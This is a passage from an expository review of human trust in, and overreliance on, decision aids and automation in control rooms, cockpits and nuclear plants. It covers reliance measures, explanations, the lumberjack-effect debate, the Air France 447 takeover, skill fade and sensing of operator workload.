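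The gain disappears if the failed sensor misleads the operator as much as it misleads the aid. If the weaker operator were right in only 120 of the 200 difficult cases, switching would give 900 correct decisions, the same as always following the aid. This is a serious limitation in a control room, where the crew and the aid often depend on the same instruments.

People also have to judge their own ability accurately. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which the automation copied each participant's behaviour, and so performed exactly as well as they did, but participants still had more confidence in themselves. In a comparison by Riley, students were more confident in their own abilities than pilots were, and less willing to hand tasks to automation. Experiments with students may therefore exaggerate how often professionals would reject a good aid.

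### Asking people and watching them

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. One of the most common, the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, has 12 statements that people rate on a seven-point scale. Reliance needs a measure of behaviour, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe three:

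- **Agreement** is how often a person's final answer matches the machine's.
- **Switch fraction** is how often a person changes their first answer to the machine's.
- **Weight of advice** is how far a person moves a numerical estimate towards the machine's, or (final − first) ÷ (advice − first).

If an operator first estimates a leak at 100 litres a minute, sees an aid's estimate of 200 and settles on 150, the weight of advice is 0.5. Agreement is the easiest measure to record, but it can mislead. On yes-or-no decisions, an operator who is right 80 per cent of the time will agree with an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time in about 74 per cent of cases without looking at it, provided the operator's errors are independent of the aid's.

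How much operators say they trust automation often does not match how much they use it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators on four simultaneous tasks. The aviators could switch on automation for any task themselves, or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped. Neither their general disposition to trust automation nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted how much they used it. They also used it about equally whether it was 70 or 90 per cent reliable.

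The aviators' use of automation depended more on the situation than on trust. They switched it on more often for tracking and managing resources than for communications or monitoring, and they accepted more prompts when they rated their workload as high. Greater use of automation was associated with better performance but not with lower reported workload. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest effect of trust, and a five-minute trial gives them little time to notice that an aid is 70 rather than 90 per cent reliable. Watkins and colleagues also found a different result in a simulated reactor, where a disposition to trust did predict how participants used automation.

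*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a wider review, is consistent with the aviator study. It found that people who trust automation more do not necessarily use it more, since the correlation between trust and use across people was quite low on average. When experimenters raised an aid's reliability, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as use.

This need not contradict Lee's results, because he followed the same people over many trials and allowed for each person's bias. An operator may use a controller more when they trust it more, even though operators with higher trust ratings do not use it more than their colleagues. A plant that surveyed its operators' trust would therefore learn little about who overrelies on an aid. It would need to know what they did when the aid was wrong.

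### Misses and false alarms

A single trust score also does not distinguish between two ways of depending on a warning system. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, uses the example of a smoke detector. Leaving the building when it sounds is compliance, while researchers in this area use "reliance" for staying inside because it is silent. The word "reliance" usually means, more broadly, using a system at all.

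In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. The aid was either perfect or right 70 per cent of the time. Some imperfect versions tended to miss collisions, while others tended to give false alarms. In earlier studies, false alarms might have had a different effect from misses simply because they were more noticeable, so Jackson and colleagues made both kinds of error equally noticeable.

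Both kinds of error lowered trust by a similar amount, but they affected behaviour differently. People whose aid gave false alarms complied with its warnings less often than people whose aid missed collisions. Those whose aid missed collisions were less willing to assume they were safe when it gave no warning. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control*, a 2006 paper, had described the same pattern. According to Yamani's account of the newer experiment, differences in trust helped explain the change in compliance but not the change in how people responded when there was no warning.

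An engineer who sets an alarm threshold therefore also influences how the crew responds to alarms and to silence. Yamani notes that an error rate of about 30 per cent is unrealistically high, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

### Why distrust can last

Operators can also stop using automation that would help them. Lee and See mention paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Disuse can sustain itself because people learn to trust a machine mainly by watching it work, and an operator who switches a controller off gets no evidence that it has improved.

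How quickly trust recovers probably depends on what the machine does. An operator can ignore an aid's diagnosis and still find out later that it was correct. An operator who switches off an automatic pump controller gets no such evidence, and Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust did not fully recover in the pasteurisation plant. A small difference in initial trust can also grow. For example, one operator may try the controller, see it succeed and use it more, while another stays in manual control and never learns how well it works.

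Trust also depends on the type and timing of errors. In the studies that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable effects harmed trust more than a large but constant one, because people can learn to correct a constant error. People still relied on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. Early failures did more lasting damage to trust than later ones. Estimates of the reliability below which trust collapses range from 60 to 90 per cent, so there is probably no general threshold.

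Distrust of a faulty machine can also spread to reliable ones. In the pasteurisation experiments, distrust of a faulty controller did not affect trust in similar ones. But *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, a master's thesis by Jackson (2026), found that people who monitored an unreliable drone alongside a perfectly reliable one trusted and used the reliable one less. Lee and See expected the specificity of trust to depend on people's goals and the information they get. Combining a good alarm filter and a weak diagnostic tool in one assistant may therefore discourage operators from using either, although none of these studies tested this.

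### Does showing confidence help?

Displaying an aid's confidence in each answer may help operators judge when to doubt it without improving their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, however, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI and so had no better answer when they doubted it.

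Uncertainty displays can also reduce checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions made with a language model, tested displays at different levels of detail. When the display marked uncertainty on individual words or parts of words, people agreed with the AI more often but were no better at detecting its errors. When it marked uncertainty on each relation the AI described, people clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches. They also said they relied on the AI more, although they did not agree with it more often. Some of them seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

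A much smaller evaluation, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), found that people were less confident in their decisions when they could see the uncertainty. More confident users accepted fewer recommendations, much as Lee's participants preferred manual control when they were sure of themselves. The evaluation found no sign that the confident users performed better, but with so few participants it could easily have missed a real difference.

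### Do explanations help?

Explanations should support the process basis of trust by showing how the machine reached its answer. Tests of this have had mixed results. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran one of the larger ones in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In its two studies, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent and 342 people judged which of two species a sparrow belonged to. The AI first detected features, such as time pressure in an email or a striped chest on a bird, and based its answer on them. It was right on eight of the ten items each person judged.

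| Support | Emails judged correctly | Birds judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The AI's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the features it detected | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with features that users could correct | 83% | 83% |

The explanations did not improve overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount over the answer alone. In the email study, they did help when the AI was wrong, which is when an explanation should help. In those cases, people who saw the features were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the answer.

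About a third of the people who could correct the features never did. In the bird study, those who made corrections were right 86 per cent of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the answer. They may have been more motivated, but motivation probably isn't the whole explanation, because leaving out the inactive users in the email study made no difference. Bogani and colleagues suggest that the approach works best when the task feels hard and the features are easy to verify.

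*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people who answered questions with an AI, fits this suggestion. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent, while the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched. By contrast, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports no effect from explaining the AI's uncertainty or its verdict. Average self-reported reliance was 33.4 and 33.9 in those two groups and 32.0 with no explanation, on a scale from 10 to 50. Self-reports do not show how the explanations affected behaviour. Together, the trials suggest that an explanation is most useful when it directs people to something they can quickly check.

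### Answering before the advice appears

Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a difficult question, saw the AI's answer, and then saw its explanation. They could revise their own answer at each stage:

| Stage | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
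| Own answer | 37.0% |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% |
| After the explanation | 48.8% |

The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time. If that held for these questions, copying its answers would have raised their accuracy by another 26 percentage points. The main problem here was that participants relied on the AI too little. Their confidence rose over the three stages, but the explanation did not improve their accuracy.

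Committing to an answer may have made people reluctant to give it up, but this experiment cannot show that because everyone in it answered first. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared different designs. Those that forced people to think for themselves, including one that required an answer before showing the AI's suggestion, reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people liked them less. *First Impressions* (2026) mentions a study by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made predictions of diabetes more accurate.

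In control rooms, the main advantage of this method is that operators would have to read the instruments before the aid's diagnosis could influence what they saw. This might have helped the students who opened every reading and still accepted the wrong answer, although that is an inference. But it would take time, and the US crews had only a minute to stop their coolant pumps, so the method seems better suited to slow diagnosis than to urgent action. It could also be harmful where the aid is much better than the operator.

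### How controllers learn a tool together

In nearly all of these experiments, one person used one machine for an hour or two. Air traffic controllers use the same tools for years, alongside colleagues who also use them. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two British operations rooms, watched trainees in simulators, and recorded discussions with 12 controllers and with instructors.

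How much the controllers trusted a tool depended on the situation. One said that about 90 per cent of what a tool did was "spot on" but had learned to be careful in particular situations. Another said that at least half of the conflicts shown when a controller wanted an aircraft to climb were not real, and that the skill lay in weeding these out. Procter and Rouncefield describe this knowledge as a map with "contours" of higher and lower trust. This is close to Lee and See's specificity, and it is what the two operators in the sensor example needed.

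In these operations rooms, controllers learned much of what a tool could do from one another. They watched each other work, exchanged tips and discussed why a colleague had used a shortcut. They worked in groups called watches, which share a shift pattern, and different watches used the same equipment in different ways. Lee and See's model allows for this, because it includes reputation and gossip. They cite an experiment in which a rumour that understated the rate of false alarms stopped people from responding more slowly. But most of the experiments treat such influences as background.

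Shared knowledge can also be wrong, as it was at Marshall. Procter and Rouncefield did not compare the controllers' beliefs with the tools' actual error rates, so their study shows how controllers adjust their trust but not how accurately.

A survey of people who had not yet used such a tool found more cautious attitudes. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, showed maritime professionals and nautical students static images of two collision risks, with advice from a simulated assistant. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of these were captains or officers of the watch. Respondents tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or suspicious, but were neutral about positive statements, such as that it was reliable. Most said its advice had not changed what they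 intended to do.

Trust did not differ clearly with age or experience, though the sample was too small to rule out moderate differences. Respondents worried about faulty sensor data, overreliance and the loss of skill, particularly among junior officers. One wrote that the officer on watch "would stop thinking by himself". The assistant's advice was always correct, so the survey could not test whether respondents would have caught an error. It records only what they expect of such a system. As with Ranes and colleagues' aviators, their use of automation may not follow from their attitudes.

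### When the system keeps changing

The controllers' knowledge of their tools is useful because a tool that failed in some situation last month will probably fail there again. This is less certain when the supplier keeps updating the software, or when the software adapts to the operator. The studies above did not test such systems, so what follows is an inference from them.

Suppose an update reduces an aid's accuracy from 98 to 80 per cent, and each time the operator sees the outcome of a case, their estimate of the aid's accuracy moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards the true figure. After ten cases, they still expect it to be right about 86 per cent of the time. If the aid diagnoses rare faults, ten cases could take years, and the supplier may have changed it again by then. Trust can also stay too low after an update improves the aid, because an operator who has stopped using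 it may never notice.

Adaptation also gives the operator less experience of each of the system's behaviours. An aid might have a good record over 500 ordinary uses but behave differently when it classifies the operator as overloaded. An operator who has seen the second behaviour succeed five times still knows very little about how often it fails. For trust to have good temporal specificity, the operator would have to know which behaviour is active and remember how each has performed, even when they are busiest.

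Colleagues' advice would also become less useful. If the aid adapts to each operator, it may behave differently for two controllers on the same watch, and one controller's warning about where it goes wrong may not apply to the other's version.

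## What happens when operators must take over from failed automation?

Misplaced trust does the most harm when automation fails and operators have to do its work by hand. They then face the same four tasks as in any upset, but start at a disadvantage because they had only been watching.

Operators must first notice the failure. Some automation sounds an alarm when it switches off, but some fails silently, like the stuck gauge at Buncefield. Operators must then rebuild their situation awareness by working out what the process is doing, what the automation had been doing about it and which readings they can still believe. O'Hara and Higgins report that many studies found displays that gave too little information about the automation's goals and current activity. Choosing a response is also harder, because a procedure may assume that the failed system is working. Finally, the operators must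 act, perhaps with skills they have not used for months.

Workload jumps because all of this comes at once, on top of the crew's existing work. O'Hara and Higgins point out that the crew may also have to reorganise. If one operator has to hold a water level by hand, someone else has to take over the procedure that operator was reading.

### Four minutes on Air France 447

The French accident investigator, the BEA, describes such a takeover almost second by second in its 2012 final report on Air France flight 447. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris over the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were monitoring the autopilot at 35,000 feet. At 2:10:05 a.m. (UTC) the autopilot switched off, followed by the automatic thrust control, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed.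 The flight controls also changed to a mode that no longer protected the plane against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up.

The co-pilots noticed the problem almost immediately. An alarm sounded, one of them said that he had the controls, and both soon remarked that they had lost their speed readings. But they worked out little more about what was happening. Neither called for the procedure for unreliable speed readings, which tells pilots what nose angle and thrust to hold. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the plane lost speed as it climbed to nearly 38,000 feet. From 2:10:51 the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

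The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot had switched off. By then the plane was falling fast with its nose still up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but none of the three identified the stall. The plane hit the ocean at 2:14:28, and everyone on board died.

The original fault made the speed on the left-hand display wrong for only 29 seconds, so the crew spent most of those four minutes dealing with a situation that had developed during the takeover. The design of the stall warning may have added to the confusion. At very low measured speeds, the system treated its input as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot eased the nose down, the input became valid and the warning started again, which could have made the right action look wrong.

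Control room operators usually have more time to take over than pilots do. The North Anna crew took sixteen minutes to confirm which steam generator was leaking. A reactor has protection systems that can shut it down without the crew, whereas a pilot or autopilot must fly a plane continuously. But a slow process also gives slow feedback. The pilots of flight 447 had four minutes to discover their mistake, while the staff at Marshall persisted in theirs for seventeen hours. Other crews kept control when their speed probes iced over, so even in aviation, the flight 447 accident shows only how a takeover can go wrong, not how often that happens.

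### More automation, harder falls

An accident also can't show whether less automation would have helped, because there is no identical flight with a simpler autopilot to compare it with. Experiments can provide that comparison. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues predict what they call the lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. They expect a higher degree of automation to improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but to make performance worse when it fails.

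Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by three of them and Huiyang Li. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation, ranked the results, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two orders matched. Tau is +1 if the orders match completely, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if there is no pattern.

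Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation. After a failure, people do equally well with the lower two and significantly worse with the highest. The three systems form three pairs. In two of them, more automation goes with a worse result, and in the third the results tie. Tau is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by a term that allows for ties:

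(0 − 2) ÷ √(3 × 2) ≈ −0.82

The answer is the same whether the extra delay is two seconds or two minutes. Tau measures how consistently results change with automation, and not by how much. These are the averages across the experiments:

| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
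| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine operation is well supported. The other three results are weaker, and each narrowly reaches or narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Results also varied between experiments. Of the nine that tested a breakdown, five found that more automation made things worse, three found essentially no effect and one found a slight improvement.

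In six experiments that moved from automation that gathers and analyses information to automation that chooses what to do, tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 after a failure. A plausible reason is that people who choose each action themselves have to keep track of the process, while people who only approve or watch do not. In the steam generator example, the risk would rise most between an aid that names the leaking generator and one that also decides how to isolate it.

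However, the figure of −0.90 comes from only two of those six experiments, both from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin, because the other four did not measure performance after a breakdown. Designers can reasonably take the boundary seriously as a hypothesis, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the figure suggests.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the automation fails and whether there is a deadline. In this invented example, a crew with a modest aid deals with a fault in 10 minutes when the aid works and 20 when it fails. With a more powerful aid, the times are 6 and 60 minutes. The powerful aid saves 4 minutes each time it works and adds 40 each time it fails, so it saves time on average unless it fails more than once in 11 uses. But if the fault damages the plant after 30 minutes, only a failure of the powerful aid leads to damage, even though that aid may be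 faster on average.

### Why the middle is not always safest

One common response is to choose an intermediate degree of automation, which is meant to keep the operator involved. A 2001 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, summarised by O'Hara and Higgins, seems to support using less automation. Students managed the atmosphere of a simulated spacecraft with help from a fault-management system. At the lowest level of automation, the system guided them in finding the fault. At the medium level, it diagnosed the fault and recommended actions. At the highest, it also carried out those actions unless the student objected within 45 seconds. In the 10 per cent of trials where the system gave no help, performance suffered at the medium and high levels but stayed more consistent at the low level.

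In a 2002 journal article about a system with the same three levels, Lorenz and colleagues report that when support failed, students took longer to identify a fault at the medium level than at the high one. Records of what the students looked at suggest why. At the high level, the automation carried out the repair, and the students used the freed time to examine the fault. At the medium level, they had to carry out the system's recommendations by hand, which kept them busy without making them think about the diagnosis.

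So the kind of work left to the operator matters more than the amount. An operator who spends the day entering someone else's decisions is "in the loop" only physically. The meta-analysis included two 2002 papers by this group and scored the effect of automation on operators' performance when it failed at −0.33 in one and +0.33 in the other.

### The nuclear crews who did not fit

The most serious challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from nuclear simulators. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. Eight crews of three operators used four versions of a computerised procedure system, one manual and three increasingly automated.

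In each scenario, the crew began with a roughly half-hour test of the plant's pressure relief system. One relief valve stuck open, and the procedure system could not continue. The crew were supposed to shut a second valve in the same line. Later, a disturbance elsewhere in the plant and then an automatic reactor shutdown activated the relief system again while the first valve was still faulty. The solution was not obvious: some crews found it, some tried less useful approaches and some never solved the problem.

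If the lumberjack effect held, crews would have coped worse with the failure as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning found no such effect on how crews handled the failure or on their workload. Situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of the prediction, and this trend accounted for about 30 per cent of the relevant variation in the scores.

This experiment does not stand alone. In Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a conference presentation, the two researchers re-examined it together with three other nuclear simulator studies:

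- In a 2009 study, automation brought a whole reactor from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of events. They flagged 17 probable cases, against 127 without such signs, and had experts examine them. They concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.
- In an experiment at the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance after failures, on awareness or on workload. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone, so this says little about crews.
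- In a 1998 study, experts had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. The researchers tried to reproduce the sorting from technical records, such as how many controllers were active and for how long. They found that almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula.

The last result also raises the problem that a real plant's degree of automation may not be a single quantity, because the plant has hundreds of automatic devices that switch on and off as conditions change. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US aviation report in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* on airlines that had tried to train pilots with a simple ladder of automation levels. Several dropped it because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic thrust and other functions in ways that do not form a ladder.

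According to the same article, only four of the 18 experiments used anyone but students. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. The meta-analysis therefore contains no direct evidence that professionals do worse when more highly automated systems fail, and no good evidence that they don't. One of the four studies had only six participants and another had three in each condition, and studies that small will usually miss a real effect.

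### What the two sides dispute

Wickens and colleagues agree that the field needs experiments like the one with licensed crews, but deny that it was a proper test. Their main objection is that a valve failed while the automated procedure system kept working and gave no wrong advice. A working aid may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and more automation may help more, but that does not show what happens when the aid itself fails.

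*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues in reply that this definition of failure is too narrow. Real automation often fails because of something it depends on. Air France 447 fits this argument, since the autopilot itself was not broken but disconnected when its speed data became unreliable. Excluding such cases would leave out much of what operators have to handle. Even so, a stuck valve that stops a procedure is a different problem from a confident but wrong diagnosis, and there is no reason to expect crews to respond to both in the same way.

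The two sides also disagree about how situation awareness was measured. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant parameters had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. This fair criticism weakens the most surprising result. The meta-analysis also used a loose measure, since it counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness. In contrast, another nuclear study (Tao, 2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures gave good performance and lower workload but reduced situation awareness.

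Eight crews is also a very small sample. With each crew working under both conditions, the average difference must be about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews for a standard test to have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The test would miss a difference half that size about seven times in ten. The researchers later added comparable data from two more scenarios and still found no effect on response times or task performance that was close to significant. That makes a large effect unlikely in this kind of task, though a modest one remains possible.

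Two further objections are harder to answer. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not have shown a trade-off even if one existed. The operators also reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, and found it harder to work with. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserve more weight. The operators may have misjudged their own performance or simply disliked an unfamiliar system, but they may also have sensed a risk that a test with one stuck valve did not expose.

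The most likely explanation is that the experiments tested different things. The meta-analysis's figure for breakdowns comes from nine experiments. In eight of them, researchers took away a student's automation and measured how the student coped alone. In the nuclear experiment, three professionals who understood the plant kept most of their automation and had to solve a problem in the equipment. All four of their scenarios involved a stuck valve, so after the first one they are unlikely to have been as surprised as the crew of flight 447. Following a procedure step by step may also leave people better informed than supervising a continuous control task.

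The lumberjack effect is therefore a reasonable warning about automation that stops suddenly or gives wrong answers, but a poor basis for predicting how much worse a licensed crew would do. An experiment that could settle this would have to make the automation itself fail, once and without warning, at several degrees of automation. It would also need far more crews than anyone has yet assembled for this purpose.

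### Which skills fade

These experiments all lasted hours or days, but Bainbridge warned that over years, experts who only watched the automation would lose the skill to take over. The evidence for this is mixed, and the results depend on which skill the researchers tested.

Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) trained 25 people extensively to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Eight months later, 17 of them ran it again without practice in between. The researchers expected a general decline in performance but did not find one. This is encouraging for plants where operators may go months without controlling something by hand. But about a third of the group did not return, and 17 people are too few to rule out a moderate loss.

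Pilots show a similar pattern, except that they largely keep their hand-flying skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the plane by hand reasonably well, although they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. The pilots of flight 447 also failed to recognise what was happening, but they handled the plane poorly as well.

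Hand skills can also decline. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator and found that flying practice affected their precision more than the time since their initial training did. In a survey described by the Flight Safety Foundation, 33 per cent of 105 responses called the loss of traditional flying skills a significant issue in daily work. One respondent said that flying by hand less often had made them more dependent on automation. These answers show that pilots are worried, but they don't measure loss of skill.

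Most recent studies of AI and skill test people who are still learning, rather than experts who may be losing a skill. One medical study comes closer to the operator's situation in a takeover, because it looked at experts working alone after getting used to help. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. But there was no comparison group, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same months.

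### What practice has to include

Practice can restore only the skills it covers. The BEA found that neither co-pilot of flight 447 had trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable speed readings there. Both had plenty of flying hours, but few of those hours prepared them for this situation. The BEA recommended more training in manual flying, including how to recognise and recover from a stall at high altitude.

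In an experiment on simulated process control, forty students received different kinds of training and then took tests immediately, two weeks later and six weeks later. Those who had drilled on particular faults were best at diagnosing those faults, but students who had learned to manage their attention and build situation awareness did better on faults they had never seen. This supports Bainbridge's view that training for unforeseen faults has to teach general strategies.

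Her other suggestion, controlling the process by hand for part of each shift, would probably maintain operators' feel for it. It may also make them better at spotting failures, since students who temporarily took a monitoring task back from automation later caught more of the automation's errors. But holding a level steady during normal operation gives no practice in deciding which of two conflicting readings to believe.

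These findings suggest a problem with automation that steps in when an operator struggles, although none of the studies tested it. Operators struggle most in confusing situations, so such a system would tend to take over the difficult cases and leave them the easy ones. After a few years, they might still control the plant well by hand on an ordinary day but have almost no experience of the conditions in which the system is most likely to fail.

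## How can a machine tell that an operator needs help?

Software that steps in when an operator struggles needs a trigger to set it off. No instrument measures the need for help directly, so designers have to use signs of it, such as a fast heartbeat, an overdue action or a falling water level. O'Hara and Higgins sort the triggers that might suit nuclear plants into six classes:

| Trigger | What the system registers | How soon it responds | How it can mislead |
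|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's command | A request for help | As soon as the operator asks | The operator may be too busy to ask, or unaware of the problem |
| Operator functional state | Brain, heart, skin or eye signals | Seconds to about a minute | Illness, excitement or a change of lighting can resemble overload |
| Task performance | Errors, slow responses, overdue actions | Only after performance has slipped | A deliberate delay looks like a failure |
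| Plant state | Levels, pressures, equipment status | As fast as the instruments | A demanding situation does not overload every crew |
| Event | A specific occurrence, such as a reactor shutdown | Almost at once | Every crew gets the same help, whether it needs it or not |
| Combination | Two or more of the above | Depends on the rule | One cause can upset several signals together |

When an operator asks for help, the machine does not have to infer the need, but O'Hara and Higgins note that operators sometimes decide that asking is not worth the extra work.

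Plant conditions and events indicate how demanding the work is, but not how well a particular crew is coping. In the complex loss of feedwater scenario at Halden, three crews started bleed and feed in time and seven did not, but a system triggered by the event would have treated all ten alike.

Combining two triggers can reduce either false triggers or missed overloads, depending on whether the system requires both or accepts either. Suppose a heart-rate trigger and a response-time trigger each detect 80 per cent of overloads and each go off in 10 per cent of normal periods, and that their errors are independent. A system that requires both will have false triggers in only 1 per cent of normal periods, but it will catch only 64 per cent of overloads. A system that accepts either will catch 96 per cent of overloads, but it will have false triggers in 19 per cent of normal periods. In practice,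 a sudden fright might affect both signals, so requiring both would prevent fewer false triggers than these figures suggest.

### What the signals can indicate

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. As mental work gets harder, theta activity (about 4 to 8 cycles a second) tends to increase at the front of the head, while alpha activity (about 8 to 13) tends to decrease further back. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, used these two changes to estimate the workload of 12 air traffic control students in a realistic simulator. EEG responds within seconds, but blinking, talking and moving also affect the recording, and controllers talk for much of their shift. Aricò and colleagues had to correct for blinks and discard segments that looked contaminated.

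Heart activity is easier to record. *Assessment of operators' mental workload using physiological and subjective measures* reports that heart rate and heart rhythm changed with mental demand in 40 men working in the control centres of cement plants, city traffic systems and power plants. *Sensitivity of the Spatial Distribution of Fixations* describes a similar finding by Pakarinen and colleagues in 22 nuclear operators who handled a simulated accident. However, heart rate is difficult to interpret because climbing stairs or having a fever also raises it.

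Stress complicates all of these measures. *Simultaneous Classification of Both Mental Workload and Stress Level* (Bagheri and Power, 2022) points out that stress and workload often change together, so a system designed to detect only one may be unreliable. An operator can also be frightened but coping well, or calm because they have not noticed a problem.

Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light. *Workload-Aware Systems and Interfaces for Cognitive Augmentation* (2020) lists changes in lighting and differences between people as unsolved problems for measuring workload from pupil size. An eye tracker can also record where an operator looks, which shows whether they had a chance to see a reading but, as the life-support experiments demonstrated, not whether they took it in.

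A secondary task is a small extra job, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slow responses suggest that the main task has left the operator little spare capacity. But the extra job adds to the workload it is meant to measure, and in an emergency an operator would be right to ignore it.

Interaction logs avoid that problem, because the system records what operators already do at the controls. Aricò and colleagues timed seven kinds of action, including handing an aircraft to the next sector and displaying its route. They adjusted the times for the number of aircraft each student had taken on, since controllers manage traffic in different ways. They used the log to assess performance, but a system could use similar times to trigger help. This would work less well in a nuclear control room on a quiet night, when an operator may rightly do nothing at the controls for a long time.

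### How accurate is the sensing?

Overload is much easier to recognise in someone whose data helped to train the model than in a stranger. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *DMG-GCN*, attempted the harder task with air traffic control trainees. They trained their model on some of the trainees, tested it on one whose data had been left out, and repeated this until every trainee had been tested. In contrast, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Biosignal-Based Attention Monitoring to Support Nuclear Operator Safety-Relevant Tasks*, pooled observations from students on a compact nuclear simulator and split the observations at random, so data from the same student could appear in both training and testing.

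Two more studies report high accuracy. Li, Zhu and Shao (2024) give figures for individual controllers in *Rapid Mental Workload Detection of Air Traffic Controllers with Three EEG Sensors*. Zhou, Yang and Liu tested operators on simulated nuclear accidents for *The Psychological State Evaluation Method of a Main Control Room Operator*.

| Study | People | What the model distinguished | Accuracy | Tested on people absent from training? |
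|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 21 air traffic trainees | Low, medium or high workload | 80.3% | Yes |
| Aricò and colleagues | 12 air traffic students | Easy or hard traffic | 75% | No |
| Li and colleagues | Air traffic controllers | Level of workload | 98.6 to 100% per person | Unclear |
| Kim and colleagues | 30 nuclear engineering students | Attentive or inattentive | About 90% | No |
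| Zhou and colleagues | 14 control-room operators | Low or high workload | 89.3% | Unclear |
| Zhou and colleagues | 15 control-room operators | Awake or fatigued | 80.0% | Unclear |

The highest figures are not necessarily the best results. Kim and colleagues had 2,656 cases of attention and 578 of inattention across all their tasks, so a program that always answered "attentive" would have been right about 82 per cent of the time. Their definition of inattention was also loose, because it relied on the students' own reports of their attention and included any wrong answer, even though people can concentrate hard and still be wrong.

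The result from Zhang and colleagues is more impressive, because guessing among three equally common levels would be right only a third of the time. The model did worst at medium workload, where a system would often have to choose whether to trigger help. Trainees had written information on the screen only at the low level and did mental arithmetic only at the high one, so the model may have partly recognised reading and arithmetic rather than difficulty. The experiment included no emergencies. Because Zhang and colleagues standardised each person's signals separately, even this model would need some data from a new controller before it could work in the same way.

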